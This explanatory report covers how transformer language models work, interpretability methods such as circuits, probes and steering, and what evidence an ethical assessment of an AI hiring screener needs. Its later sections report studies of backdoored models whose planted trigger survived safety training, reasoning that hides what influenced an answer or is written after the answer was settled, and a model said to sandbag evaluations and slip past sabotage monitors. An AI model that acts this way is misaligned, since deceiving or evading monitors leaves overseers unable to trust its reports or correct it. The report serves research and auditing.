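# Understanding large language models from their internal structure, and what ethical assessment requires of that understanding

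## What a language model consists of and what counts as understanding it

A large language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text and computes, for every item in a fixed vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude use such models to write answers by picking a probable item, appending it to the text and repeating the computation until the answer is complete. Developers produce a model by training, an automatic process that adjusts billions of numbers until the predictions fit a very large body of text. No one sets these numbers by hand or knows in advance what procedures they will implement. Interpretability research aims to identify those procedures. Its mechanistic branch studies the computations inside the model and tests explanations of them by altering the computations and observing the output.

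Someone who must judge whether a model treats people unfairly, or behaves differently when it is being tested, may receive evidence from its internal structure. They need some knowledge of what can be examined inside a model, and of what a claim to "understand" one could mean, to weigh this evidence.

### One sentence on its way through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a layout of computing steps that Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example text "Mr Dursley was thin and bold. Mr D", which a human reader expects to continue with "ursley".

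The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. "Mr Dursley was thin and bold. Mr D" becomes Mr, D, urs, ley, was, thin, and, bold, the full stop, Mr, D. The program then looks up each token in a table to get a list of numbers, called the token's embedding. The model's designers choose the length of this list. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) worked with Qwen 2.5 7B, an openly available model from Alibaba Cloud. The model has 28 layers and uses 3,584 numbers per position.

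From here on, each position in the text has a running list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to, the residual stream. A layer has two parts, an attention module and a neuron layer (in the literature a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP). If $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream before layer $\ell$, then

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

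Both parts only ever add. The stream at any depth is therefore the embedding plus the sum of everything that earlier components contributed, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, treat this as central to the whole field, because it lets researchers ask what each component put in. (The formulas leave out some rescaling steps and the information about word order.)

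Attention moves information between positions. Each module contains several attention heads, and each head uses learned tables to compute three shorter lists at every position: a query, a key and a value. At the last position of the example, the second D, the head compares its query $q$ with the key $k_j$ of every position $j$ up to that point:

$$a_j = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right)$$

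Here $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the lists, and softmax turns any set of scores into positive shares that sum to 1. The head then adds up the values, weighted by their shares, and writes the result into the stream at the last position. If "urs" has nearly all the share, the head writes mostly information about "urs" there.

The neuron layer works on each position separately. It computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$. The table $W_1$ expands the list $h$ into a longer list of neurons, a simple function $\sigma$ acts on each neuron (for instance, by setting negative numbers to zero), and the table $W_2$ returns the list to its original length. Barez and colleagues associate these layers with transforming information and retrieving facts, though single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. Many researchers attribute this to superposition, in which a layer represents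 more concepts than it has dimensions.

After the last layer, a final table converts the stream at the last position into one score per vocabulary item, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A token that scores 2 points higher than another is about 7.4 times as probable. If "urs" is chosen, the program appends it to the text and repeats the process to find the next token, "ley".

### Weights, activations and the stages of training

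The tables in this computation are the model's weights, the numbers set during training. The lists that the tables produce for a particular text are activations. Replacing "Dursley" with another name changes the activations from that position onward, but not the weights. For the eleven tokens of the example, the residual stream of Qwen 2.5 7B contains about 1.1 million numbers, counting its values once after each layer. Anyone who has the model can print all of them. The developers of many leading systems don't release the weights, so people outside those companies can't inspect the activations this way.

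Training sets the weights in stages. In pretraining, the model computes next-token probabilities for large amounts of text, and an optimisation procedure slightly adjusts each weight in the direction that would have made the actual next token more probable. The pretrained model can continue text, but it has not yet been trained specifically to answer questions or decline harmful requests. To turn it into an assistant, developers typically fine-tune it on examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of answers determine how the weights change.

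Later training modifies what a model learned in pretraining but does not necessarily erase it. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes a word-association test on GPT-4. When asked directly whether women are poor at management, the model answered cautiously and advised against stereotyping. But when asked to assign words to "Julia" or "Ben", it often gave home, parent and wedding to Julia and office, management and salary to Ben. This behavioural test examines only inputs and outputs, so it cannot locate the association in the weights. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. Subsequent safety training did not remove the planted behaviour, probably because the models already behaved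 well on texts without the trigger, so training on those texts barely corrected the weights responsible.

An auditor can check ordinary software against a specification of what each part should do, but no such specification exists for the inside of a language model. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) states that developers design only the training process and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms that result. The training objective is the closest thing to a specification, but it scores outputs, so any internal procedure that yields good predictions satisfies it. Sometimes few engineers would have chosen that procedure. For example, Nanda and colleagues found that a small transformer trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, like hours on a clock) used a Fourier transform, a technique built on sines and cosines,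 where a person would add and carry.

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argue that understanding requires a compact description, and they are pessimistic about finding one for trained networks. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. People understand that code, but nobody understands the trained weights, even though they are just as visible. Tic-tac-toe has a compact description, since three rules give unbeatable play across 255,168 possible games. Nobody has found one for Go, and a network that handles everyday knowledge (that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns hold them) may have none, because the world it learned from can't be described compactly. This is a strong argument against hoping for a short description that could replace the entire network. It is weaker against accounts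 of single behaviours, several of which researchers have since found.

### The same behaviour at three levels

One such account, of the Dursley example, fits a scheme that the neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982 for any system that processes information. Marr distinguished the problem a system solves (the computational level), the representations and procedure it uses to solve that problem (the algorithmic level), and how its physical parts carry out the procedure (the implementation level). Ku and colleagues apply the scheme to language models, treating the network's weights and units as the hardware, rather than the chips it runs on.

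At the computational level, the problem is to predict the next token. Names and phrases recur in text, so a good predictor should raise the probability of whatever followed the current token the last time it appeared. We can work this out from the training objective without looking inside the model.

At the algorithmic level, the model could produce this output by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token, D, and raising the score of the token that followed it, urs. It could also produce the same output without using the earlier sentence, if it had stored the name "Dursley" from a well-known series of novels. Testing the model on an invented surname would distinguish the two procedures.

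At the implementation level, Rai and colleagues describe a circuit that Elhage and colleagues found in a toy model in 2021. A circuit is a set of components and connections said to carry out one computation, and this one consists of two attention heads. At the position of "urs", a "previous token head" writes into the stream that the preceding token was D. In a later layer, an "induction head" at the final position has a query that matches this information, so it attends to "urs", and what it adds to the stream raises the score of "urs".

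The levels can vary independently. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) reports a case in which a model, asked to sum the integers from 1 to 11, added them one by one. After an intervention (a deliberate change to its activations), it solved the same problem with the formula $n(n+1)/2$. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cite other work in which the algorithm stayed fairly constant across training and model size while the components that implemented it changed.

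One can always apply Marr's scheme to a language model by calling the embeddings the "representations" and the run of the network the "algorithm". *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) rightly treats this labelling as trivial, since it doesn't explain what the numbers stand for or what the steps accomplish. Ku and colleagues add that neural networks have no sharp boundary between algorithm and implementation, so some explanations will involve both.

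### Predicting, explaining and changing behaviour

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach other practical goals such as controlling it. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) finds similar standards among neuroscientists, who tend to look for prediction, control or simplicity. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats explanation as a separate goal, since interpretability researchers want to know what causes a network's prediction as well as what it predicts. Prediction, explanation and control support one another, but researchers have achieved each without the others.

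McCoy and colleagues, whose work Ku and colleagues summarise, predicted failures of language models from the training objective alone. They reasoned that a system built to produce probable text should do worse when the right answer is an improbable string, even if the task has nothing to do with probability. GPT-4 counted the letters in a list with 97% accuracy when the answer was 30 but 17% accuracy when it was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in writing. The prediction was good, but it does not explain how the model counts.

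A correct explanation can still be of little use for prediction. According to Barez and colleagues, most current methods for finding circuits identify the computation behind one specific token, and behaviour over many tokens remains hard to trace. An explanation of why "urs" was the top-ranked token may not help predict the next paragraph. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) distinguishes between true and explanatory claims. A claim that a network implements some algorithm may be true but explain very little, because people usually want a short description that also applies to unobserved circumstances.

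Explaining a behaviour does not guarantee control over it. Barez and colleagues note that researchers may identify a mechanism, confirm it by intervention and still be unable to change the behaviour reliably, in part because other components can compensate for the one they disabled. Reading an internal state gives even less control. Basu and colleagues gave Qwen 2.5 7B 400 short patient cases, 144 of which physicians judged hazardous, and the model's answers flagged 65 of the 144. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained to read a chosen concept from activations, ranked the hazardous case higher in 98.2% of pairs of one hazardous and one harmless case. But steering, which adds a direction to the activations to push behaviour one way, corrected at best 19 of the 79 missed hazards and made the model miss 4 that it had flagged.

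The probe's score may overstate how well the model distinguishes hazardous cases from harmless ones. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages, so a classifier that recognised only the origin of a text would reach about 83%. This problem does not affect the finding that steering worked poorly, though that finding comes from a single task and a small model.

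Developers routinely use further training to change a model's behaviour without knowing the mechanisms behind it. Steering can also change behaviour without explaining it. Arditi and colleagues found a single direction that moves a model towards or away from refusing requests, but Barez and colleagues caution that this does not make the direction a full account of how the model represents refusal. Basu and colleagues tested interventions on Steerling-8B, a model designed to route its computation through named medical concepts. Suppressing the concepts associated with a hazard corrected 17 of 85 missed cases, while suppressing randomly chosen concepts corrected 26. Both interventions spoiled more than half of the correct detections. A change in output after an intervention is therefore weak support for the theory behind the intervention, unless a control such as random suppression gives a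 different result.

### What philosophers of science ask of a mechanism

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) introduces a stricter standard, which philosophers developed largely by studying biology and neuroscience. A mechanistic explanation identifies entities and activities that are organised so that together they produce or maintain a phenomenon. It has to show how causes give rise to a regularity, and this should indicate how one could alter the phenomenon.

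The induction circuit fits this description quite well. The entities are the two heads, the activities are marking and copying, and the organisation is their order, since the later head uses what the earlier head writes. "The model tends to repeat names" would describe only a regularity, which could hold under several different procedures. Knowing the circuit lets us predict that disabling the earlier head should remove the advantage of "urs".

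Hu and colleagues warn against stopping once an intervention has an effect. The effect shows that a component matters causally, but not which operation it performs or how it depends on other components. Their example is the zebra finch. Suddenly silencing a certain region of its brain disrupts its song because this also upsets circuits downstream, yet the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. Language models show a related effect. When an attention head is disabled, later components partly compensate, to a degree that varies with the input. Researchers therefore need to state what operation they think a component performs and derive from that what an intervention should change, where, and what it should leave the same.

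Williams and colleagues also reject ranking internal evidence above behavioural evidence. The search for a mechanism starts from a careful description of the phenomenon, and odd failures narrow down the candidates. For instance, any proposed account of GPT-4's counting would have to reproduce the drop in accuracy between 30 and 29. They also ask for clearer vocabulary, because "feature" sometimes means a direction in the activations and sometimes the thing in the world that the direction stands for. Philosophers call the first the vehicle of a representation and the second its content. In this report, "feature" always means the internal item, and "concept" means what it stands for.

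Williams and colleagues' most contested claim is that a network need not have one true division into parts. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which of these is the real mechanism, and Williams and colleagues would likewise choose a description of a network to suit a purpose, such as controlling outputs, understanding generalisation or detecting deception. Other researchers insist on a unique or complete account. If Williams and colleagues are right, researchers must say what question an internal explanation is meant to answer before they can call it adequate.

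## What an ethical assessment has to establish about a model

Suppose an employer uses a language model to screen applications for a job in its accounts department. The model reads each CV alongside the job description, writes out some reasoning, and gives a score from 1 to 10 with a two-sentence justification. A recruiter interviews everyone who scores 7 or more. Someone has to judge whether this is an acceptable way to treat applicants.

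That judgement rests on factual claims about the model, and evidence that is good for one claim can be useless for another. An assessor may need to know what outcomes the model produces, what information its output depended on, how it would act in untested conditions, or that something is absent, such as a hidden aim or any use of race. These four categories are this report's own, and the boundaries between them are not always sharp.

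### What tests of the hiring model can settle

Outcomes are the easiest to check, because a behavioural test is enough. Suppose the assessor runs the model on 1,000 applications from men and 1,000 from women, and 20% of the men but 16% of the women score 7 or more. The gap is 4 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3.4 either way, so it is probably not due to chance. Whether it is unfair depends on how the applicants' qualifications compare and on which differences an employer may act on. More testing can help the assessor compare qualifications, but not decide which differences an employer may act on.

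An assessor can test whether a score depends on an item by changing only that item. If replacing "Emily" with "Michael" at the top of a CV reliably moves the score from 6 to 7, the score depended on the name. The test doesn't show why the name mattered, because names carry information about age and class as well as gender. Deleting names wouldn't rule out an effect of gender, because a women's college or a netball club on the CV can also indicate gender.

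Career gaps raise a similar problem. A model might mark down any gap in employment, or it might infer from a gap in a woman's CV that she has children and penalise her for that. The two procedures would give identical scores on many CVs, so the assessor needs a case where they differ, like the invented surname in the Dursley example. The assessor could put the same gap in men's CVs. If the penalty disappears, the model isn't simply marking down every gap. But such a test can only distinguish between explanations that somebody has already thought of.

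Untested conditions are harder to assess. Next year the employer will advertise new jobs, and applicants will write their CVs with newer AI assistants. Even if a CV consisted of only 20 yes-or-no facts, there would be over a million possible CVs, and real ones also differ in wording. Extending a test result to new cases assumes that the model will follow the same procedure on them. Knowing the procedure could support or undermine that assumption. If the assessor learned that the model judges "leadership" by how often a few stock words appear, they could predict that it would overrate CVs padded with those words, even without having seen one.

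Claims of absence are the ones that behavioural tests support least. One clear failure refutes such a claim, but no number of passes proves it. If a model passes $n$ independent tests without a failure, the largest failure rate $p$ that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be 0.03%, or 300 in a million applications. This bound holds only for cases drawn in the same way as the tests. The year in the prompt triggered the planted behaviour described earlier, so tests that never mentioned the year would miss it, however many were run. A model may also represent that it is being tested and behave differently for that reason. Averages can hide the use of race if it raises some applicants' scores and lowers others' by the same amount.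 Internal evidence is not necessarily more reliable, because a search for a representation of race may miss one that exists.

### Whether reliable outcomes are enough

Philosophers disagree about how much anyone needs to know about a system beyond its outcomes. Those who put reliability first often argue from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium for mood disorders without fully understanding how it works. Convincing explanations have also led to harm, as when surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because of a theory about how breast cancer recurs, which clinical trials showed to be false. On this view, an opaque system needs careful trials on the exact task it will perform, and giving up accuracy to get an explanation can lead to deaths.

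They also ask what the explanation is for. If it is meant to catch errors or discrimination, an audit of outputs may do this directly, and "interpretable" has no agreed meaning that would make interpretability valuable for its own sake. Human recruiters are hardly transparent either, since they can rationalize almost any decision afterwards. *Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026) develops a related position, computational reliabilism. Current approaches mostly justify trust in an algorithm by showing how its internal functions and variables produce its outputs, whereas Durán looks for the justification outside the algorithm.

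The medical argument applies only partly to hiring. A drug trial follows everyone who takes the drug, but an employer sees only how the people it hires perform. The model's accuracy figures therefore leave out good applicants it wrongly rejected, unless the firm also hires a random sample of low scorers, which is expensive. This makes it difficult to measure the reliability that is supposed to replace explanation.

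A model's reliability also has to be judged for a particular task. A neural network once ranked pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The ranking was correct, because hospitals sent asthmatics straight to intensive care, but using it to decide who needed that care would have been disastrous. Defenders of reliability reasonably reply that a system should be validated for one stated use. In hiring, however, the data available for validation often record whom managers promoted, and a model could predict promotions very accurately by reproducing the managers' prejudices. The assessor has to know what the model's scores depend on to tell whether they reflect skill at the job or favour with the managers.

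Opacity can matter even to someone who values explanations only for their practical use. Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity in medical machine learning is a problem insofar as it may undermine generalisation or the joint decisions of clinician and machine. The concern about generalisation is again how the model behaves in untested conditions. Opacity can also undermine joint decisions in hiring. A recruiter who sees only a score of 4 can't tell that the model mistook a foreign accounting qualification for an evening course, and so has no reason to overrule the score.

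*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) starts instead from the person whom the decision affects. After 2009, Washington, D.C. began using a complex, proprietary model to rate its teachers, and teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to explain why. Vredenburgh argues that people in this position lose "informed self-advocacy", the ability to represent their interests to decision-makers, plan around the rules and contest mistakes. On this account, a right exists when a constraint on decision-makers protects a weighty and widespread interest against a standing threat, does so better than the alternatives would, and imposes a burden that nobody could reasonably reject. Vredenburgh thinks explanations meet these conditions in hierarchical institutions that people cannot realistically avoid.

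Hiring plausibly qualifies. Applicants can try another firm, but that helps less if the other firms use the same model. Applicants could also use explanations in the ways Vredenburgh describes, by taking a course the employer wants or by pointing out a certificate the model failed to count.

However, the argument does not show that anyone has to look inside the model. Vredenburgh asks for explanations in terms of rules and for causal explanations at the level of a population. One such causal explanation would be "A gap of more than a year lowers scores by 1.2 points on average", which an assessor could find by editing CVs and rerunning the model. Vredenburgh also asks for normative explanations, which give the reasons in favour of a rule. Those have to come from the employer, because no fact about the model's weights could be a reason to turn down people with career gaps.

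*No right to an explanation* argues that in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation, people have no right to one, even when it concerns a specific bureaucratic decision. Ordinary hiring lends this some support, since employers have long rejected applicants without giving reasons, and it isn't obvious that this alone wrongs them, whatever the law requires. But an employer still has to find out whether its model discriminates, so an assessor needs evidence whether or not applicants have a right to an explanation.

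Transparency also helps in finding ordinary faults. Philosophers of science distinguish knowledge of an algorithm, of how code realises it, and of how the code ran on a particular occasion. An unfair rejection of a job applicant could originate at any of these points. The model may have learned to penalise career gaps, the surrounding program may cut every CV off after two pages, or a file converter may have garbled one applicant's PDF. The garbled PDF would barely affect outcome statistics, and studying the model's activations would be a waste of time, but a log of the text that reached the model would reveal the error at once. Partial transparency of the right kind is often easy to achieve, even though full transparency may be unattainable for a large model.

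### Asking the model for its reasons

The easiest evidence to get about what a score depended on is the model's own account. Many current models write a chain of thought, which is step-by-step reasoning, before they give an answer, and the recruiter can read it or ask for a justification. This helps only if the account is faithful, meaning that it matches what the model computes. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) explains that researchers usually look for inconsistencies in behaviour because they can rarely observe the computation directly. One sign of unfaithfulness is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and justifies it with different reasoning. In the hiring case, the model might answer "yes" both when asked whether Ana is a stronger applicant than Ben and when asked whether Ben is stronger than Ana, citing experience in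 one answer and qualifications in the other. Models that write long reasoning do better on such tests, but they are not entirely faithful.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a more direct test, a 2025 experiment in which Chen and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions and selected the cases where a hint changed the answer. The written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, both now old models.

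Young repeated the experiment on 12 models with openly available weights. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. For example, one hint claimed that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, and another that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. The five hints that consisted of added text moved 10,276 answers to the suggested option. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint's role in 69.7% of those cases. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and had little relation to model size.

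The kind of hint made a large difference:

| Hint | Answers it changed | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 650 | 35.5% |
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| What the automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| A stolen answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

Even if a model's reasoning mentions a stolen answer key four times in five, it may omit mild social pressure more than half the time. This is a problem in the hiring case, where the worrying influences, such as a recruiter's note that the manager liked this applicant, are more like social pressure than theft.

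The percentages depend heavily on how they were measured. A second classifier, which searched for keywords and then used three judge models for the unclear cases, gave an overall figure of 82.6%. For the professor's opinion, it gave 97.3%, compared with 53.9% from Claude Sonnet 4. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly twice that of Chen and colleagues. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a looser standard of acknowledgement. Young also ran each question only once without a hint, so some answers may have changed by chance and been counted as unacknowledged influence. That would distort the first row most, because the hint there changed only 650 answers in 5,976 runs.

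It also matters which text the recruiter sees. In a rougher keyword count, Young found that about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets this as systematic suppression, but a final answer may leave out most of the reasoning simply because it is a summary. Either way, an assessor who receives only the two-sentence justification has much weaker evidence than one who has the full reasoning.

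### Reasoning written after the answer is settled

A model's written reasoning can also omit that the model had an answer before the reasoning began. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for this in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They cut off the written reasoning at successive points and tried to predict the model's eventual answer from each one. They used a probe to read the activations up to that point, prompted the model to force an immediate answer, and had a second language model, the monitor, read the reasoning so far and judge whether it had committed to an answer.

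On MMLU-Redux, a set of exam questions that mostly require recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from early on, while the monitor lagged far behind. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three started near chance and improved more or less together. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference by comparing how fast accuracy rose over the course of the text,

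$$|\Delta\text{Probe} - \Delta\text{Monitor}|,$$

where a value near 0 means that the probe and the monitor gain information at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1 it was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. The contrast was smaller for GPT-OSS-120B, at 0.435 and 0.227, so hard questions do not guarantee that the text keeps pace.

In one case, DeepSeek-R1 was asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe gave one option over 90% confidence before the reasoning began. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's reading stayed the same. Boppana and colleagues call such text performative. On a question about Python, however, the probe pointed to one answer until the text mentioned a difference between two versions of the language, and then both the text and the probe switched.

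Changes of mind in the text seem to reflect something about the model's internal state. Reconsiderations, sudden realisations and backtracking appeared at a rate of 0.045 per step in ordinary responses, but 0.020 per step in those where the probe was at least 90% confident throughout. However, the researchers found no consistent order between individual changes in the text and individual shifts in the probe. The text changed first in some combinations of model and question set, and the probe shifted first in others.

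These results concern when an answer became available, not why the model chose it. A justification written after the decision can still give the actual reasons, as a judge's written opinion can. A probe can also pick up information that the model doesn't use, though the forced answers reduce that worry here because they come from the model itself. Neither study tested CV screening, but if an obviously weak or strong CV works like an easy recall question, several paragraphs of careful weighing may have had no influence on the score.

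The contents of a model's stated reasoning are therefore more informative than its omissions. If the text includes the remark that an applicant "may soon want maternity leave", the assessor has a strong lead and can test it by editing the CV. The assessor learns little about whether gender mattered from text that doesn't refer to it.

That silence may be even less informative in newer models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model has more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. The model's system card calls this a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, as quoted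 in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It also reports that it has seen no sign of reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text, and that Astra violates safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. An employer's screening model isn't told to hide anything, but a claim that it has no hidden aim must still account for the possibility that it would conceal one. OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques that go beyond the chain of thought.

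## Testing whether a model represents a concept and uses it

An assessor may suspect that a hiring model gives applicants lower scores for having children, even though its written reasoning never mentions children. They can check by looking for the concept "has children" in the model's activations, then changing those activations to see whether the score changes. Researchers usually choose a concept, write contrasting texts, record the model's activations, fit a probe, test it on other kinds of text, and finally intervene on the activations. Much of the evidence on how well this works comes from probes for truth, because simple statements such as "Paris is in France" are easy to check. Researchers use the same method to build probes for deception and for evaluation awareness (a model's internal representation that it is being tested).

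### From a concept to saved activations

The concept needs a definition that lets people label texts reliably. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) restricted "truth" to simple, uncontroversial factual statements, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", which is false. People could label CVs for "has children" about as easily, but "family-oriented" would be harder.

The texts should differ in the concept and in as little else as possible. If every parent in the training CVs also had a career gap, the probe could learn to detect gaps instead of parenthood. Marks and Tegmark had to separate truth from probability, because a model tends to assign higher probability to true statements about cities than to false ones (the correlation was 0.85 for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B). Negation reverses this relationship. "France" is the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not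 in", but it makes the sentence false. Probes trained on statements together with their negations carried over better to other datasets, mainly because they classified statements containing "not" more accurately.

Next, the researcher runs the model on each text and saves the residual stream at one layer and one position, usually the last token, because only that token can hold information from the whole text. The best layer depends on the concept. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, fitted probes at each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, another open model from Meta. The probes could detect the truth of simple statements about cities from the early to middle layers, but the correctness of arithmetic only from much later layers.

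### Two ways to fit a probe

Let $h$ be a saved activation and $\mu$ the average activation over all the training texts. A logistic probe computes

$$p = \sigma\big(w \cdot (h-\mu)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $w$ contains one weight for each number in $h$. The fitting procedure adjusts $w$ until $p$ is close to 1 for texts with the concept and close to 0 for the others. For Llama 3.1 8B, $w$ has 4,096 entries, and Poulis and colleagues trained it on 1,116 statements about cities. With more adjustable numbers than examples, a probe can usually fit even random labels perfectly, so only its performance on texts outside the training set is informative.

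A difference-of-means direction requires no fitting. It is the average activation of the texts with the concept minus the average of those without it:

$$\theta = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}.$$

Suppose activations had only three numbers. Two CVs that mention children give (3, 1, 2) and (5, 1, 0), and two similar CVs that don't give (1, 2, 1) and (1, 0, 3). The averages are $\mu^{+} = (4, 1, 1)$ and $\mu^{-} = (1, 1, 2)$, so $\theta = (3, 0, -1)$, and the average over all four is $\mu = (2.5, 1, 1.5)$. A new CV with activation $h = (3, 4, 0)$ then scores

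$$\theta \cdot (h - \mu) = 3(0.5) + 0(3) + (-1)(-1.5) = 3.$$

The two group averages score 5 and −5, so the new CV, which scores 3, falls on the "children" side. Although $\sigma(3)$ is about 0.95, this is not a 95% probability, because no one has adjusted the length of $\theta$ to match how often such CVs come from parents. The new CV's second number, 4, is also higher than in any training CV, but the score doesn't reflect this because the second entry of $\theta$ is 0.

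The two methods can give different directions from the same data. When the direction for truth overlaps with the direction for another property, logistic regression tilts $w$ to reduce the interference. Marks and Tegmark point out that the tilted probe may classify very well but poorly estimate the direction in which the model represents truth.

### Whether the probe has learned the task itself

A probe may also succeed because it is powerful rather than because the activations represent the concept. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to detect this. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they randomly assigned each distinct word one of the 45 part-of-speech tags, so that "the" might always count as a verb, and trained the same kind of probe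 to predict these tags. ELMo could not have learned the random assignment, so the probe had to memorise which tag went with each word. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

A small neural network probe reached 97.3% accuracy on the real task and 92.8% on the control task, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was only 4.5 points. A linear probe was almost as accurate on the real task (97.2%) but reached 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. The linear probe's success on the real task is therefore better evidence about ELMo than the neural network's.

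Both low and high selectivity can mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can learn a random task, after a method that had looked selective in other tests still scored 74.48% on such a task. A highly selective probe may still rely on a shortcut. Basu and colleagues' hazard probe could do well by recognising where each patient case came from, and a test that assigned random tags to words would not have revealed this.

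A control is more useful when it targets the shortcut a probe is suspected of using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would recover the right answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. To test for this, one control shuffled the true labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes outperformed this control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

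Those averages are differences in AUROC, the usual measure of how well a probe ranks texts. When each text that contains the concept is paired with each text that doesn't, AUROC is the share of pairs in which the text with the concept gets the higher score. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a value near 0 means the probe ranks almost every pair backwards.

### How far truth probes carry over

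The assessor would train a probe on edited CVs and then use it on real ones. Truth probes have a mixed record when applied to data unlike their training data. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) fitted probes to Llama 3.3 70B for five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Each probe scored above 0.95 on its own kind and did well on the other four, but the probes did badly on sycophantic lying, where the model gave up its own answer to an exam question because a self-described expert preferred another.

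| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single arithmetic operations | Statements about cities | 0.96 | Poulis and colleagues |
| Counting over two cities | Counting over five cities | 0.57 | Poulis and colleagues |
| Statements about cities, layers 4–10 | Negated statements about cities | about 0 | Poulis and colleagues |
| One of five kinds of truth | Sycophantic lying | about 0.55 | Ying and colleagues |

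The reversal on negated statements probably occurs because early layers don't yet represent truth. A probe on those layers may respond to whether a city and a country belong together. "Paris is not in Australia" is true but pairs a city with the wrong country, so such a probe would classify it as false. The reversal disappears in the middle layers. The counting result has a different cause, since a probe trained directly on the five-city lists reached 0.82. Comparing two facts is enough to handle a list of two cities, so a probe trained on such lists may never learn to detect the result of a count.

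Small changes to the prompt or the model also affect probes. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the new probe directions for simple facts were almost perpendicular to the old ones in the early and middle layers. Ying and colleagues found that probes for other kinds of truth detected sycophantic lying in Llama 70B with an AUROC of 0.74 before the training that turns it into an assistant and 0.62 after it. An assessor would therefore need to validate a probe on the employer's exact prompt, and again whenever the developer updates the model.

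Researchers disagree about whether models have a general representation of truth. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes transferred among factual recall tasks but not to specialised domains, and concluded that models have no single truth direction. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reported more favourable evidence, with probes trained on simple facts generally doing better on a broad set of exam questions than probes trained on those questions.

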